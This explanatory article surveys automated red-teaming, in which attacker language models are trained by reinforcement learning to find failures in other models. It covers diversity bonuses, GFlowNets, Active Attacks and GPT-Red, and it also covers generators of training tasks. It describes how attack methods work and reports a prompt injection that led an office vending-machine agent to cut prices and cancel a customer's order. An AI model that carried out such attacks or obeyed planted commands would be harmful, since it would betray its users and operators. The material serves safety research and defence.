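# Attacker Models as Generators of Training Data and Self-Play Opponents for Language Models

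## What attacker models are and how they can supply training data

Red-teaming is the practice of attacking a system to find its faults before malicious attackers do. The name comes from military exercises in which a "red team" plays the enemy. Companies that build large language models ask testers to coax a model into giving dangerous instructions, leaking private data or obeying a stranger's command in a web page. Human testers are slow and expensive, so developers increasingly give the job to a second language model. They prompt or train this attacker model to write inputs that make another model fail.

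Besides going into a safety report, the failures that an attacker model finds in another model can be used to train that model. This holds for arithmetic and programming as much as for refusing to help with a crime, so a technique from safety research may also be useful to people who simply want more capable models.

### One round of the loop

In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) describe a system with three parts. The attacker writes a prompt, the defender (the model under attack) replies, and a judge decides whether the reply counts as a failure. The judge may be a moderation classifier, which sorts text into harmful and harmless, or another language model that answers a yes-or-no question about the reply. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that produce a failure.

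*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system. It starts from a seed, a plain request such as one for a program that deletes government files. The attacker reasons privately about how to disguise the request, then rewrites it. The defender sees only the rewritten version, and it also reasons privately before replying. The judge then labels whether the rewritten request is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal.

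These labels determine the reward. The defender gains a fixed amount for a harmless reply and loses the same amount for a harmful one. It gains a further amount for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one, and loses that amount for answering a harmful request or refusing a harmless one. The attacker receives the negative of the defender's score, plus a bonus if the rewritten request is harmful when the seed was harmful, or harmless when the seed was harmless.

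Liu and colleagues include harmless seeds, such as a request for a program that reads public government files, because a defender facing only harmful requests could win by refusing everything. If the harm and refusal scores are each worth 1 point, refusing a harmful request earns the maximum of 2. Refusing a harmless request earns 1 point for doing no harm and loses 1 for refusing, for a total of 0, while a sensible answer earns 2. Mixing both kinds of seeds therefore penalizes over-refusal, which means turning down harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

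After the reward is assigned, some developers train only the attacker and leave the defender fixed. Liu and colleagues train both, using a single model for the two roles. This is self-play, in which a model, or copies of it, supplies both the challenges and the attempts to meet them.

### Reinforcement learning on language models

In reinforcement learning, a model produces text, a judge or some other mechanism gives it a score (the reward), and training adjusts the model's weights so that high-scoring text becomes more likely. Researchers call the model in this role a policy. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

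Reward alone is a poor guide. An attacker model can drift towards garbled strings that happen to trigger the classifier and that no user would ever type. To prevent this, Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, subtract a penalty and train their attacker to maximise

expected reward − β × KL(attacker ‖ reference).

The reward here is a toxicity classifier's estimate of the probability that the defender's reply is harmful. The reference is the attacker before training. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over texts the attacker writes, of the logarithm of the ratio of the attacker's probability for the text to the reference's. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities move further apart.

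The number β controls how strongly the objective penalizes the attacker for drifting from the reference model. The best possible attacker under this objective gives each prompt its old probability times exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the total is one. If one prompt always works (reward 1) and another never does (reward 0), training makes the working prompt about 7.4 times likelier relative to the other when β is 0.5, and about 22,000 times likelier when β is 0.1. The attacker would still almost never produce a string of gibberish that had one chance in 10⁴⁰ under the reference model, even with the larger factor.

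Much of the work on reasoning models uses a method called GRPO, for group relative policy optimization, which Zhihong Shao and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It deals with the problem of a baseline. Whether a reward of 1 is good news depends on what the model usually earns on that task. An older method, PPO (proximal policy optimization), trains a second network of similar size to predict this. GRPO does without the second network. It samples a group of answers to the same question and gives answer *i*, with reward rᵢ, the advantage

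Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose a model gives eight answers to a mathematics question and two are correct. A verifier, a mechanical check against the known answer, gives each correct answer a reward of 1 and each wrong answer 0. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), about 0.433. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation. This is 0.75/0.433, about +1.73, for each correct answer and −0.25/0.433, about −0.58, for each wrong one. Training makes every token of the two correct answers more likely and every token of the six wrong ones less likely, and each correct answer has three times the weight of each wrong one.

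If all eight answers are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from that question. Much of the interest in attacker models as a source of training tasks comes from this problem, because a learner that improves keeps running out of questions that it sometimes gets wrong.

Group size also matters. Shao and colleagues sampled 64 answers per question. Nathan Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that GRPO often runs with many samples because an answer's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the others in its group.

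GRPO also limits how far a single update can go. It compares each token's new probability with its old one and gives no further credit once the ratio leaves a set range. The standard version adds a KL penalty, with β at 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*. Researchers disagree in practice about whether the penalty is necessary. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO collapsed without it, and error rose during training. Those models started from scratch and earned reward rarely, and only at the end of an attempt. *Seirênes* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) switched the penalty off and still reports gains in mathematics, but it began with capable models and balanced its problems by difficulty, which may explain the difference.

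### Three uses of a discovered failure

A successful attack produces a record of a prompt, a reply and a verdict. Developers can use it in three ways, each with different requirements for the record.

To use the record of attacks as a test result, developers need only a reliable judge of which attacks succeeded. They count how often attacks succeed, change the model, and count again. The count is no longer useful if the same attacks are used in training, because the model may learn to resist only those prompts. To avoid this, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI, in *GPT-Red*, train on the weaker half of a set of attacks and keep the stronger half for evaluation.

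Safety training data must indicate how the defender should have responded to an attack. Yun and colleagues get this with little effort by showing the defender the attacks that succeeded against it, along with an instruction to refuse, and then fine-tuning it on the attacks paired with its refusals. Liu and colleagues train the defender with a reward instead of written example answers. Refusal is not always the right response. In a prompt injection, where an outsider plants a command in an email or web page that an assistant reads, the assistant should ignore the command and finish the user's task.

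A failure can serve as a training example for general ability only if the task is worth doing and has a correct answer. The attacker has to make the learner give a wrong answer that a verifier can check, but the answer doesn't have to be harmful.

An invented problem shows the conversion. A coat costs 200 euros. The shop raises the price by 10 percent and then cuts the new price by 10 percent. What does the coat cost now? The price rises to 220 euros and then falls by 22, so the answer is 198. Suppose the learner gets this right in seven of eight attempts. An attacker model then adds a remark below the question that a rise and a cut of the same percentage cancel out. The remark is false but plausible, and the learner now answers 200 in six of eight attempts.

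The question and the remark together are now a training example. The remark changed nothing about the coat, so the answer is still 198 and nobody has to relabel it. Two attempts succeeded and six failed, so the advantages are the same as before, +1.73 for the attempts that worked out the tenth of 220 and −0.58 for those that took the shortcut. After enough examples like this one, the learner should be more likely to do the calculation whatever the text around the question suggests. Seirênes, the system of Zhang and colleagues, applies this idea to competition mathematics, with one model in both roles.

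The conversion can go wrong if the attacker's remark changes the correct answer. If the attacker had written that the shop takes the cut from the original price, the right answer would be 200, and training towards 198 would teach the learner to ignore relevant information. A validity gate, which decides which generated tasks may enter training, has to keep such items out. The remark must also not be too effective, because if the learner fails all eight times, GRPO has no correct answer to reinforce.

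It is also hard to classify this example as safety or capability, because a model that isn't misled by a stray sentence is both harder to defraud and better at mathematics.

### Two meanings of "capability-neutral"

Some safety researchers want methods that make models safer without making them more powerful, because more powerful models can do harm as well as good. Safety work can improve a model's general abilities as a side effect. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, call these gains "capabilities externalities" and ask researchers to report them alongside their safety results. *Safetywashing* (2024) uses a related term, "differential safety progress", for technical improvements that raise a model's safety disproportionately to its other attributes.

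For attacker models, "capability-neutral" can mean two things. A training run is neutral in effect if it leaves the trained model's general ability unchanged. Developers can measure this by running the usual benchmarks on versions of the model with and without the training. In *GPT-Red* (2026), the announcement of its attacker model, OpenAI claims that robustness to prompt injection increased and normal capabilities were unaffected. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner require AI agents to reduce failures such as deception while largely preserving general capability.

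A component, such as an attacker, a judge, a set of prompts or the code that runs the loop, is neutral in reuse if it does not help anyone build more capable models. The defender's benchmark scores cannot measure this, because the help would go to a different model in a different project.

If a run of Liu and colleagues' loop leaves the model's mathematics score unchanged, the run is neutral in effect. The loop is still not neutral in reuse, because much of the same code will train a reasoner if the harm judge is replaced with an arithmetic verifier and the seeds with mathematics problems. A file of harmful requests with matching refusals is neutral in reuse, since it offers almost nothing to someone who wants a model that is better at mathematics. But training on that file is not neutral in effect, because a model that trains on it too heavily may start refusing ordinary work.

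Hendrycks and Mazeika's advice does not separate a method's effect from its potential for reuse. They recommend measuring a method's impact on benchmarks to find out whether it can be used to increase general capabilities. Their worksheet on adversarial training, which means training a model on inputs chosen because they make it fail, shows what such a measurement can miss. The method they assess, for image classifiers, makes training considerably more expensive and lowers accuracy on ordinary images, so by the benchmark test it does not appear to advance general capabilities. Yet they add that other research on adversarial training had improved the overall performance of language models. In 2022, two years before GRPO, they judged this to be a one-off gain with little room for more.

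The distinction matters more as AI systems take over parts of AI research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) argues that automation could speed up both safety and capabilities research, but that safety may be harder to accelerate because it is harder to measure. Attacker models are among the safety tools that scale with computing power, and OpenAI hopes they will let safety keep pace. Whether they improve the balance between safety and capabilities depends on how adversarial training affects a model's general ability, and on how much the attackers, judges, tasks and training loops behind it would help a developer who only wanted a more capable model.

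## How attacker models are built, from prompts to reinforcement learning

Until 2022, developers mostly relied on people to write questions that tested whether a chatbot would give offensive replies. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) gave that job to a language model. The attacker and the defender, a chatbot, both ran on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. The attacker wrote questions that might open a conversation, the chatbot answered them, and a smaller version of Gopher judged whether each answer was offensive.

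### Four methods from 2022

The simplest way to get questions from an attacker is zero-shot prompting, which means giving it an instruction without examples. Perez and colleagues prompted the attacker with a single line that began a numbered list of questions to ask someone. They sampled half a million distinct questions, and 18,444 of them (3.7 percent) drew an offensive reply.

Few-shot prompting adds examples to the instruction. To generate each new question, the researchers sampled five examples from the half million earlier questions, weighting each by exp(10r), where r is the judge's estimate of the probability that the reply was offensive. A question with r = 1 was therefore about 22,000 times more likely to be chosen than one with r = 0.

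Supervised learning changes the attacker's weights. Perez and colleagues fine-tuned Gopher on the questions that had drawn offensive replies, so that it would write similar questions. They stopped after one pass through the data to keep its questions varied.

For reinforcement learning, the researchers started from that fine-tuned model and rewarded each new question with −log(1 − r), where r is the judge's estimated probability that the reply is offensive. The reward is 0.7 at 50 percent, 2.3 at 90 percent and 4.6 at 99 percent, so it is much larger for near-certain attacks than for promising ones. They also used a KL penalty to keep the attacker close to the fine-tuned model, and tried three strengths of it.

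The table gives the share of questions that drew an offensive reply and the Self-BLEU score for each method. Self-BLEU measures how many short word sequences a question shares with other questions from the same method, so a higher score means less variety.

| Method | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompting | 3.7% | 42.3 |
| Few-shot prompting | 7.7% | 44.3 |
| Supervised learning | 8.7% | 49.8 |
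| Reinforcement learning, KL weight 0.40 | 13.9% | 51.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, KL weight 0.35 | 27.7% | 79.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, KL weight 0.30 | 42.3% | 84.4 |
| Questions by paid human testers | 11.7% | 48.5 |

With the strongest penalty, reinforcement learning roughly matched the paid testers in both success rate and variety. Weakening the penalty tripled the success rate but removed most of the variety. At the weakest setting, 78 percent of the questions contained the word "invisible" because the attacker had learned to repeat one hypothetical that worked.

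The human testers also asked offensive questions more often than the attacker model did, a difference the success rates don't show. About 36 percent of the human testers' questions were offensive, compared with at most 19.5 percent of those from the large attacker. Perez and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of testing complement each other.

*No Offense Taken* (2023) repeated the comparison with a much smaller attacker, built from GPT-2 Large. Its results suggest that reinforcement learning depends heavily on how often the attacker succeeds before training. It raised the success rate of a fine-tuned attacker from 42 to 69 percent, but an attacker that started at 3.7 percent reached only 4.2 percent. Reinforcement learning can make a model's existing successful attacks more frequent, but it has little to learn from when those successes are rare.

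### Why the attacker repeats itself

Most of the attackers that followed maximize the objective from the previous section, expected reward minus a KL penalty. With π for the attacker, π_ref for the attacker before training and R(x) for the average reward that prompt x earns, it is

J(π) = E[R(x)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where E is the average over the prompts that the attacker writes.

Without the KL term, J is just the average reward. An average cannot exceed its largest value, so an attacker that always writes the best prompt does at least as well as one that uses a mixture. If a thousand prompts work equally well, using all of them gives the same J as using one. Pure reward maximization therefore permits mode collapse, in which a generator repeats a few successful patterns.

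The KL term ought to prevent it. In this notation, the best attacker under the full objective is

π*(x) = π_ref(x) × exp(R(x)/β) / Z,

where Z rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Substituting π* into the objective gives J(π) = β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*), which is highest when π equals π* and the divergence is zero. Under π*, two prompts with equal rewards keep the relative frequencies they had before training. Variety among equally good attacks survives, at least on paper.

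A well-defended target makes this hard to achieve. Suppose that one in a million of the untrained attacker's prompts always succeeds and the rest always fail. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the weight of the successful prompts by e¹⁰, about 22,000, and still only 2 percent of the trained attacker's prompts succeed. Lowering β to 0.05 multiplies their weight by e²⁰, about 485 million, and the success rate rises to 99.8 percent. But at that setting, a prompt that worked 80 percent of the time would end up 55 times rarer, relative to its starting frequency, than one that always works, so a β low enough to make successful attacks common also removes most of the slightly less reliable ones.

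Training may never reach π*. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, with one adjustable score for each prompt and no KL term, the average update to a prompt's score is proportional to π(x) × (R(x) − average reward). If two attacks earn the same above-average reward, the one that the attacker already writes ten times as often gets an update ten times as large, so its lead grows. Training can't reinforce an attack that the attacker never happens to write.

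*Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) tested two obvious fixes. The first was raising and lowering β, but no value tested gave attacks that were both effective and varied. The second was raising the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 2.0, which made the model's word choices more random and its attacks more varied, but not varied enough.

### Rewarding novelty and sampling in proportion to reward

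Hong and colleagues' own remedy adds bonuses to the reward for each prompt:

R(x) − λ₀ log π(x) + λ₁B₁(x) + λ₂B₂(x).

The KL penalty is unchanged, and each λ sets the weight of its bonus. The term −log π(x) is an entropy bonus, which is larger for prompts the attacker is less likely to write. B₁ is the negative of the prompt's Self-BLEU overlap with everything the attacker has written so far in training. B₂ penalizes similarity in meaning. It subtracts the similarity between the new prompt's embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and the embedding of each earlier prompt.

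The two novelty terms depend on a memory of past prompts, so an attack earns less reward each time the attacker repeats it. When Hong and colleagues used the entropy bonus alone, variety barely improved, because an attacker can choose at random among a handful of old prompts without finding new ones. Adding the novelty terms made the attacks much more varied without lowering their success rate, which rose against chatbots that follow instructions.

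Hong and colleagues got their most striking result against Llama-2-7b-chat, a Meta model with extensive safety training that had given no toxic replies in Meta's published tests. An attacker with only 137 million parameters found 196 prompts that drew replies a classifier labeled toxic. Some of these labels may be mistakes. In the four exchanges that the paper prints, the questions are innocuous and the replies are confused rather than abusive (in one, the model denies that children can support their parents), yet the classifier put the probability of toxicity between 51 and 94 percent.

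In *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) ran the novelty method against the same Meta model with a different judge, Llama Guard. The method found no successful prompts, which gives further reason for doubt. The two experiments also differed in other ways, so the judge may not explain the whole difference in results.

Lee and colleagues replaced reward maximization with a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, a training method that aims to sample each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward. They define that reward as

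G(x) = T(x)^(1/β) × π_ref(x)^(1/γ),

where T(x) is the judge's toxicity score, averaged over several replies, and π_ref(x) is high for natural-sounding text. The constants β and γ set how sharply each factor counts. For each prompt, training then reduces the squared error

(log Z + log π(x) − log G(x))²,

and adjusts Z along the way. The error is zero when π(x) = G(x)/Z, which is the proportional sampling that the method aims for. If the attacker writes a prompt more often than its share, the error pushes that prompt's probability down, however well the attack works.

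When γ is 1, G(x)/Z has the same form as π*, the optimum of the ordinary objective, with the logarithm of toxicity as the reward. The GFlowNet mainly changes how training reaches this distribution. Its error formula applies to any prompt, including old, stored ones, so training can return to attacks that the current attacker no longer generates.

The method was sensitive to β and γ. Against Gemma-2b-it, a small Google model with safety training, only 11.6 percent of the prompts from the GFlowNet alone succeeded. Lee and colleagues therefore added a second stage. They collected all the first-stage prompts that passed thresholds for toxicity and naturalness, then fine-tuned the original, untrained attacker on them, weighting every prompt equally. The success rate rose to 85.2 percent. Against the Meta model, GFlowNet training took 42 hours and the second stage about two more, while the novelty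 method took more than four days.

They also tested the attacks on models not used in training. A plain reinforcement learner had succeeded against Gemma-2b-it with 98.5 percent of its prompts, but nearly all of them were the same. Those prompts worked 90.8 percent of the time on a Mistral model and never on nine others. Prompts from the two-stage method succeeded between 23 and 77 percent of the time on each of the ten. A prompt that exploits one model's quirk is of little use as training data for another model.

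### Separating goals from attacks

Both approaches assume that one judge can recognize every failure, but no such judge exists for prompt injection. For example, a reply that contains a link is a failure if an attacker planted the request for it in a web page, but fine if the user asked for it.

Beutel and colleagues get around this by generating the attacker's goals separately. They ask a language model for a long, varied list of goals, each with a yes-or-no question that tests whether a reply meets it. A language model can also convert a collection of human-written attacks into goals and questions. The attacker then receives one goal at a time, together with a simple example attack that rarely works. Its reward is the probability that a judge answers yes to that goal's question. It is also rewarded for staying close to the example, which helps keep attacks on different goals distinct.

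An attacker may still use the same trick for every goal. To discourage this, Beutel and colleagues have it make five attempts at each goal during training. Before each new attempt, the attacker is given a record of its earlier ones, and the more the new attempt resembles the closest of these, the lower its reward. They compare embeddings of the attempts after removing the directions that distinguish one goal from another, so the similarity mostly reflects style and tactics.

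The reward multiplies its parts, including success and novelty, instead of adding them. An exact copy of an earlier successful attack therefore receives almost no reward, because its novelty score is close to zero. If the parts were added, the copy would still receive full credit for success.

The attackers were about the size of GPT-3.5, and the defender was the stronger GPT-4 Turbo. The table shows results for attempts to elicit unsafe content, averaged over three training runs of each method. The diversity scores measure how far apart the attacks' embeddings are.

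| Method | Success rate | Diversity | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example in the prompt, no training | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Novelty bonuses (Hong and colleagues) | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Separate goals, single attempt | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Separate goals, several attempts | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Separate goals, several attempts, style reward | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

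Runs with novelty bonuses varied widely around their average, with a reported spread of 42 percentage points. The success rates also overstate how often attacks achieved their goals. Judged by the goals' own yes-or-no questions, only 15 percent of single-attempt attacks and 3 percent of multiple-attempt attacks did so. Half of the success reward in this experiment came from a general moderation classifier, and the attackers often earned that half while ignoring the goal.

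For prompt injection, the goal's question was the only measure of success, so the attacker could not use this shortcut. On goals not seen in training, the untrained attacker succeeded 2 percent of the time. Training with several attempts raised this to 42 percent, or 35 percent with the style reward, while the attacks stayed nearly as varied as the untrained model's. Separating the goals seems to work best when nothing else earns a reward.

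### Retraining the defender

In all of these systems the defender stays fixed, so an attack that works once works for the rest of training. Liu and colleagues found that attackers trained against a fixed defender settle on one tactic. Yun and colleagues noticed a subtler version of the problem in GFlowNet attackers. The prompts varied in wording and scored well on the usual embedding measures of variety, but many were requests for the same kind of thing, such as a stranger's home address. Yun and colleagues proposed measuring variety by the category of harm instead.

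Active Attacks removes the easy targets after each round of training. In each round, the attacker trains against the defender, and the system saves every prompt that succeeds. It then fine-tunes the defender to refuse those prompts, so the attacker gains nothing by repeating them. Next, it resets the attacker to its untrained state and clears its stored experience. The new attacker has to find weaknesses that the previous one missed. The variety of prompts stopped increasing after about five rounds, and a final attacker then trained on the saved prompts from all of them.

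Retraining the defender added only 6 percent to a training run of about 23 hours. To compare the prompts as training data, Yun and colleagues fine-tuned four small models on 1,024 prompts from each method, then attacked the fine-tuned models with every method. Models trained on prompts from Active Attacks resisted 99.7 percent of attacks on average, compared with 91.0 percent for prompts from the GFlowNet alone, 82.9 percent for prompts from the novelty method, and 39.6 percent with no safety fine-tuning.

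Yun and colleagues also report a 400-fold gain, from 0.07 to 31.28 percent, which compares the success rates of two attackers against each other's defenders. Prompts from Active Attacks got past a GFlowNet-trained defender 31.28 percent of the time, while prompts from the GFlowNet got past a defender trained with Active Attacks 0.07 percent of the time. This supports the claim that the Active Attacks prompts cover a wider range of attacks, but it does not mean the attacker became 400 times stronger.

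Yun and colleagues collected the prompts by attacking a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but the prompts also helped protect a much larger one. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on them resisted 99.3 percent of attacks. Fine-tuning on GFlowNet prompts instead gave 70.5 percent, slightly less than the 71.8 percent from the prompts of an attacker that had no training and was given only five examples.

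### GPT-Red

In July 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-Red, which combines several of these ideas on a far larger scale. OpenAI trained it mainly for prompt injection, in a wide range of realistic scenarios. Each scenario has a threat model, which specifies what the attacker controls and what counts as a successful attack. GPT-Red might control part of a local file, a banner on a web page, the body of an email or the output of a tool. It sends an attack, observes the response and tries again.

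GPT-Red trains alongside a varied group of defender models. It earns a reward for causing a valid failure, while the defenders earn theirs for resisting the attack and also completing the original task, so they can't succeed by ignoring everything in an email. As the defenders improve, old attacks stop earning rewards, much as in Active Attacks but without the pauses and resets. Having many defenders should also make it harder for GPT-Red to succeed by exploiting a quirk of one model, as the plain reinforcement learner did against Gemma-2b-it.

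OpenAI used as much computing power on GPT-Red as on some of its largest post-training runs, and describes this amount as unprecedented for work purely on safety. Post-training is everything developers do to a model after it has learned to predict text.

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human red-teamers by recreating a public prompt-injection contest, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red had not trained on the contest's scenarios or goals. It found a successful attack in 84 percent of the scenarios, while the human red-teamers found one in 13 percent. These percentages count scenarios rather than attempts, so they reflect persistence as well as skill, though persistence is one of the main reasons to use a machine.

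OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on an AI agent that runs a vending machine in the company's office. GPT-Red practiced on a simulation and then attacked the real agent. It achieved all three of its objectives: it cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, had the agent order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and canceled another customer's order.

OpenAI used earlier versions of the attacker in training each of its production models since GPT-5.3, then used the finished GPT-Red to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6. One family of attacks that an early version discovered worked more than 95 percent of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10 percent on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the three GPT-5.6 models.

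However, Sol resists GPT-Red's direct attacks better than its indirect ones. Direct attacks, in which the user tries to override higher-priority instructions, succeed only 0.05 percent of the time. For indirect attacks, which arrive through tools and outside content, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports a rate of 3.77 percent, about 75 times as high. GPT-Red's attacks had helped to train Sol. OpenAI measured both rates in scenarios it had kept out of training, which guards against memorized prompts but not against familiarity with GPT-Red's methods, so a different attacker might succeed more often.

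A model can also become harder to attack by becoming less useful. OpenAI says normal capabilities were unaffected, based on tests of general capabilities and over-refusal. The text of the announcement gives no scores and does not name the tests, so readers cannot tell how large a drop OpenAI would still have described as no effect.

Scores for whole releases do not show whether adversarial training reduces a model's capability. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety and capability report for the model's August update, compares the model with earlier releases. On HealthBench Professional, a test of medical work, GPT-5.6 Sol scores 54.0 and GPT-5.5 Instant scores 38.4. The two models differ in much more than their exposure to GPT-Red, so adversarial training could have slightly lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score despite the overall gain. Only a comparison of the same model trained with and without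 GPT-Red's attacks would reveal such a loss.

OpenAI has kept GPT-Red for internal use. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models*, the company considers it too dangerous to give anyone else access. OpenAI explains in more measured terms that keeping the attacker separate from its deployed models denies outsiders the malicious skills GPT-Red learned, while the deployed models still become more resistant to attacks. Although OpenAI has withheld the trained attacker, its announcement outlines the method by describing the scenarios, the rewards and the group of defenders.

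## How a generator is rewarded for tasks of useful difficulty

An attacker that looks for harmful replies can be rewarded every time the defender fails, with little risk to the training, because the defender can always reply well by refusing the request or ignoring the planted command. A mathematics or programming task, however, may have no solution. For example, no amount of training will enable a learner to find two even numbers with an odd sum.

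Let s be the solve rate, the share of the learner's attempts at a task that succeed. An attacker that earns one point per failure has an average reward of 1 − s, so it earns the most from tasks the learner never solves, including impossible ones. A generator meant to teach the learner needs a reward that is high for tasks the learner solves only some of the time.

### Why the learner needs both successes and failures

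GRPO, as explained earlier, needs a group that contains both right and wrong answers. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out exactly how much a mixed group contributes. If k of G answers are correct, the update from that question is

σ × (average direction of the correct answers − average direction of the wrong ones),

where an answer's direction is the change in the model's weights that would make that answer more likely, and σ = √(k(G − k))/G is the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

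When k of the G answers in a group are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − k/G)/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The combined weight of the correct answers is therefore (k/G)(1 − k/G)/σ. The numerator is the variance of the rewards, σ², so this weight equals σ. The wrong answers have the same combined weight with the opposite sign. In a group of eight, σ is 0 when none or all of the answers are correct, 0.33 when one is, 0.43 when two are and 0.5 when four are.

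At a solve rate of s, the variance is s(1 − s). This equals 1/4 − (s − 1/2)², so it peaks at 1/4 when s is one half and falls to zero when s is 0 or 1. GRPO scales its update by the square root of the variance, which is the standard deviation σ. Dr. GRPO, a variant that does not divide by σ, scales it by the variance itself. The square root makes GRPO's curve fairly flat in the middle. At a solve rate of 0.2, σ is still 80 percent of its maximum. A generator therefore doesn't need to produce tasks with a solve rate of exactly one half, as long as it avoids rates close to 0 or 1.

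Groups can also lack contrast by chance. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all G attempts in a group have the same outcome with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. With eight attempts, that probability is under 1 percent for p = 0.5, 17 percent for p = 0.2 and 66 percent for p = 0.05. Bay and Yearick put the overall share of such groups at 44 percent for the 215,608 problems in Big-Math, a mathematics collection with recorded solve rates.

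Training logs show a similar amount of waste. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reports that in a run on MATH, a set of competition problems, with eight answers per question, 58.77 percent of the 16,882 training steps produced groups with no variance. The share rose from 53.6 percent early in training to 61.8 percent late. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) isolated 190 problems that a small model either always solved or always failed in 512 attempts. When the model trained on these alone, the KL penalty dominated the updates, so training mostly kept the model from changing.

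One remedy is to prioritize questions with a high variance of success, meaning those the learner sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. *LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) did this and reached higher final accuracy, in some cases with a third of the training steps. But as the learner improves, it comes to answer these questions reliably, and a generator can replace them only if its reward favors new questions of intermediate difficulty.

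### Guaranteeing a solution

Researchers who trained agents in mazes and simulated bodies faced this problem before researchers working on language models did. In *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues, 2017), a proposer called Alice sets a task by performing it. After Alice moves through the environment, changes things and stops, a second policy, Bob, has to undo what Alice did or, if the environment can be reset, repeat it. Alice's performance shows that the task is possible.

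If Alice takes t_A steps and Bob takes t_B, their rewards are

Alice: γ × max(0, t_B − t_A)
Bob: −γ × t_B,

where γ sets the scale. When Bob runs out of time, t_B is the number of steps that Alice left over. With a limit of 80 steps, Alice earns 60γ for a 10-step task that Bob fails, since t_B is then 70. A 30-step task that Bob fails earns only 20γ. The best task for Alice is therefore the simplest one that Bob can't do, and once Bob learns it, Alice has to find something slightly harder.

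In a small grid world with a light switch, a key and a door, Alice's tasks at first involved no objects, then one, then two and three. Not counting the self-play episodes, Bob later learned to reach a flag behind the door in far fewer episodes than an agent trained only on the flag task. On a harder task with a simulated swimming worm, self-play led to earlier rewards, but final performance was about the same as with an existing exploration method.

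A demonstration is possible only when the proposer can do the task itself and the environment can be reversed or reset. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, removed this restriction with a method called PAIRED. An adversary designs a maze by placing the walls, the start and the goal. Two agents then try to solve it: the protagonist, which is the learner, and an antagonist on the adversary's side. The adversary's reward is

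regret = antagonist's score − protagonist's score.

In decision theory, regret is the difference between the reward from a choice and the highest reward any choice could have produced. Nobody knows the best possible score in a new maze, so the antagonist's score is used instead. To reduce noise, regret is estimated as the antagonist's score on its best attempt minus the protagonist's average score. The adversary and the antagonist train to increase this estimate, and the protagonist trains to reduce it.

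Suppose an agent scores 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for failing. If walls surround the goal, both agents score 0 and the regret is 0, so the adversary gets no reward for an impossible maze. In an empty room both agents score 1, and the regret is again 0. If the antagonist always solves a maze and the protagonist solves it one time in five, the regret is 0.8.

Dennis and colleagues compared PAIRED with a minimax adversary, which, like a pure attacker, is rewarded only for lowering the protagonist's score. This gives it an incentive to build mazes with unreachable goals. On a difficult hand-made test called Labyrinth, protagonists trained with PAIRED succeeded in 40 percent of trials, compared with 10 percent for those trained with the minimax adversary and none for those trained with randomly placed walls. On another test, called Maze, protagonists trained with PAIRED succeeded in 18 percent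 of trials and the other two groups in none. In a simulation of a hopping robot, the minimax adversary drove the robot's reward to zero as soon as the researchers removed the limits on the adversary's strength, and the reward stayed there.

Regret has two weaknesses as a measure of teaching value. A solvable maze that neither agent solves scores zero, so the adversary gets no reward for building it, even if the protagonist could learn from it. Regret is also highest when the antagonist always succeeds and the protagonist never does, but a learner trained with GRPO would learn nothing from a task it always fails. Dennis and colleagues point out that if faster solutions score higher, the adversary gains most from the easiest task that the protagonist still fails. Such a task is close to the learner's abilities, so occasional success is likely but not guaranteed.

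### Turning the solve rate into a reward

With language models, the learner's own attempts can replace the antagonist. If one of several attempts succeeds, the task has a solution that the learner can find. Applied to a single model, PAIRED's estimate is the score of the model's best attempt minus its average score. This equals 1 − s when at least one attempt succeeds, where s is the fraction that succeed. If every attempt fails, both scores are 0, so the reward is 0.

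*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu et al., 2025) uses this same formula but presents it as a measure of how much the learner can gain from a task. The proposer's reward is 1 − s, or 0 if no attempt solves the task.

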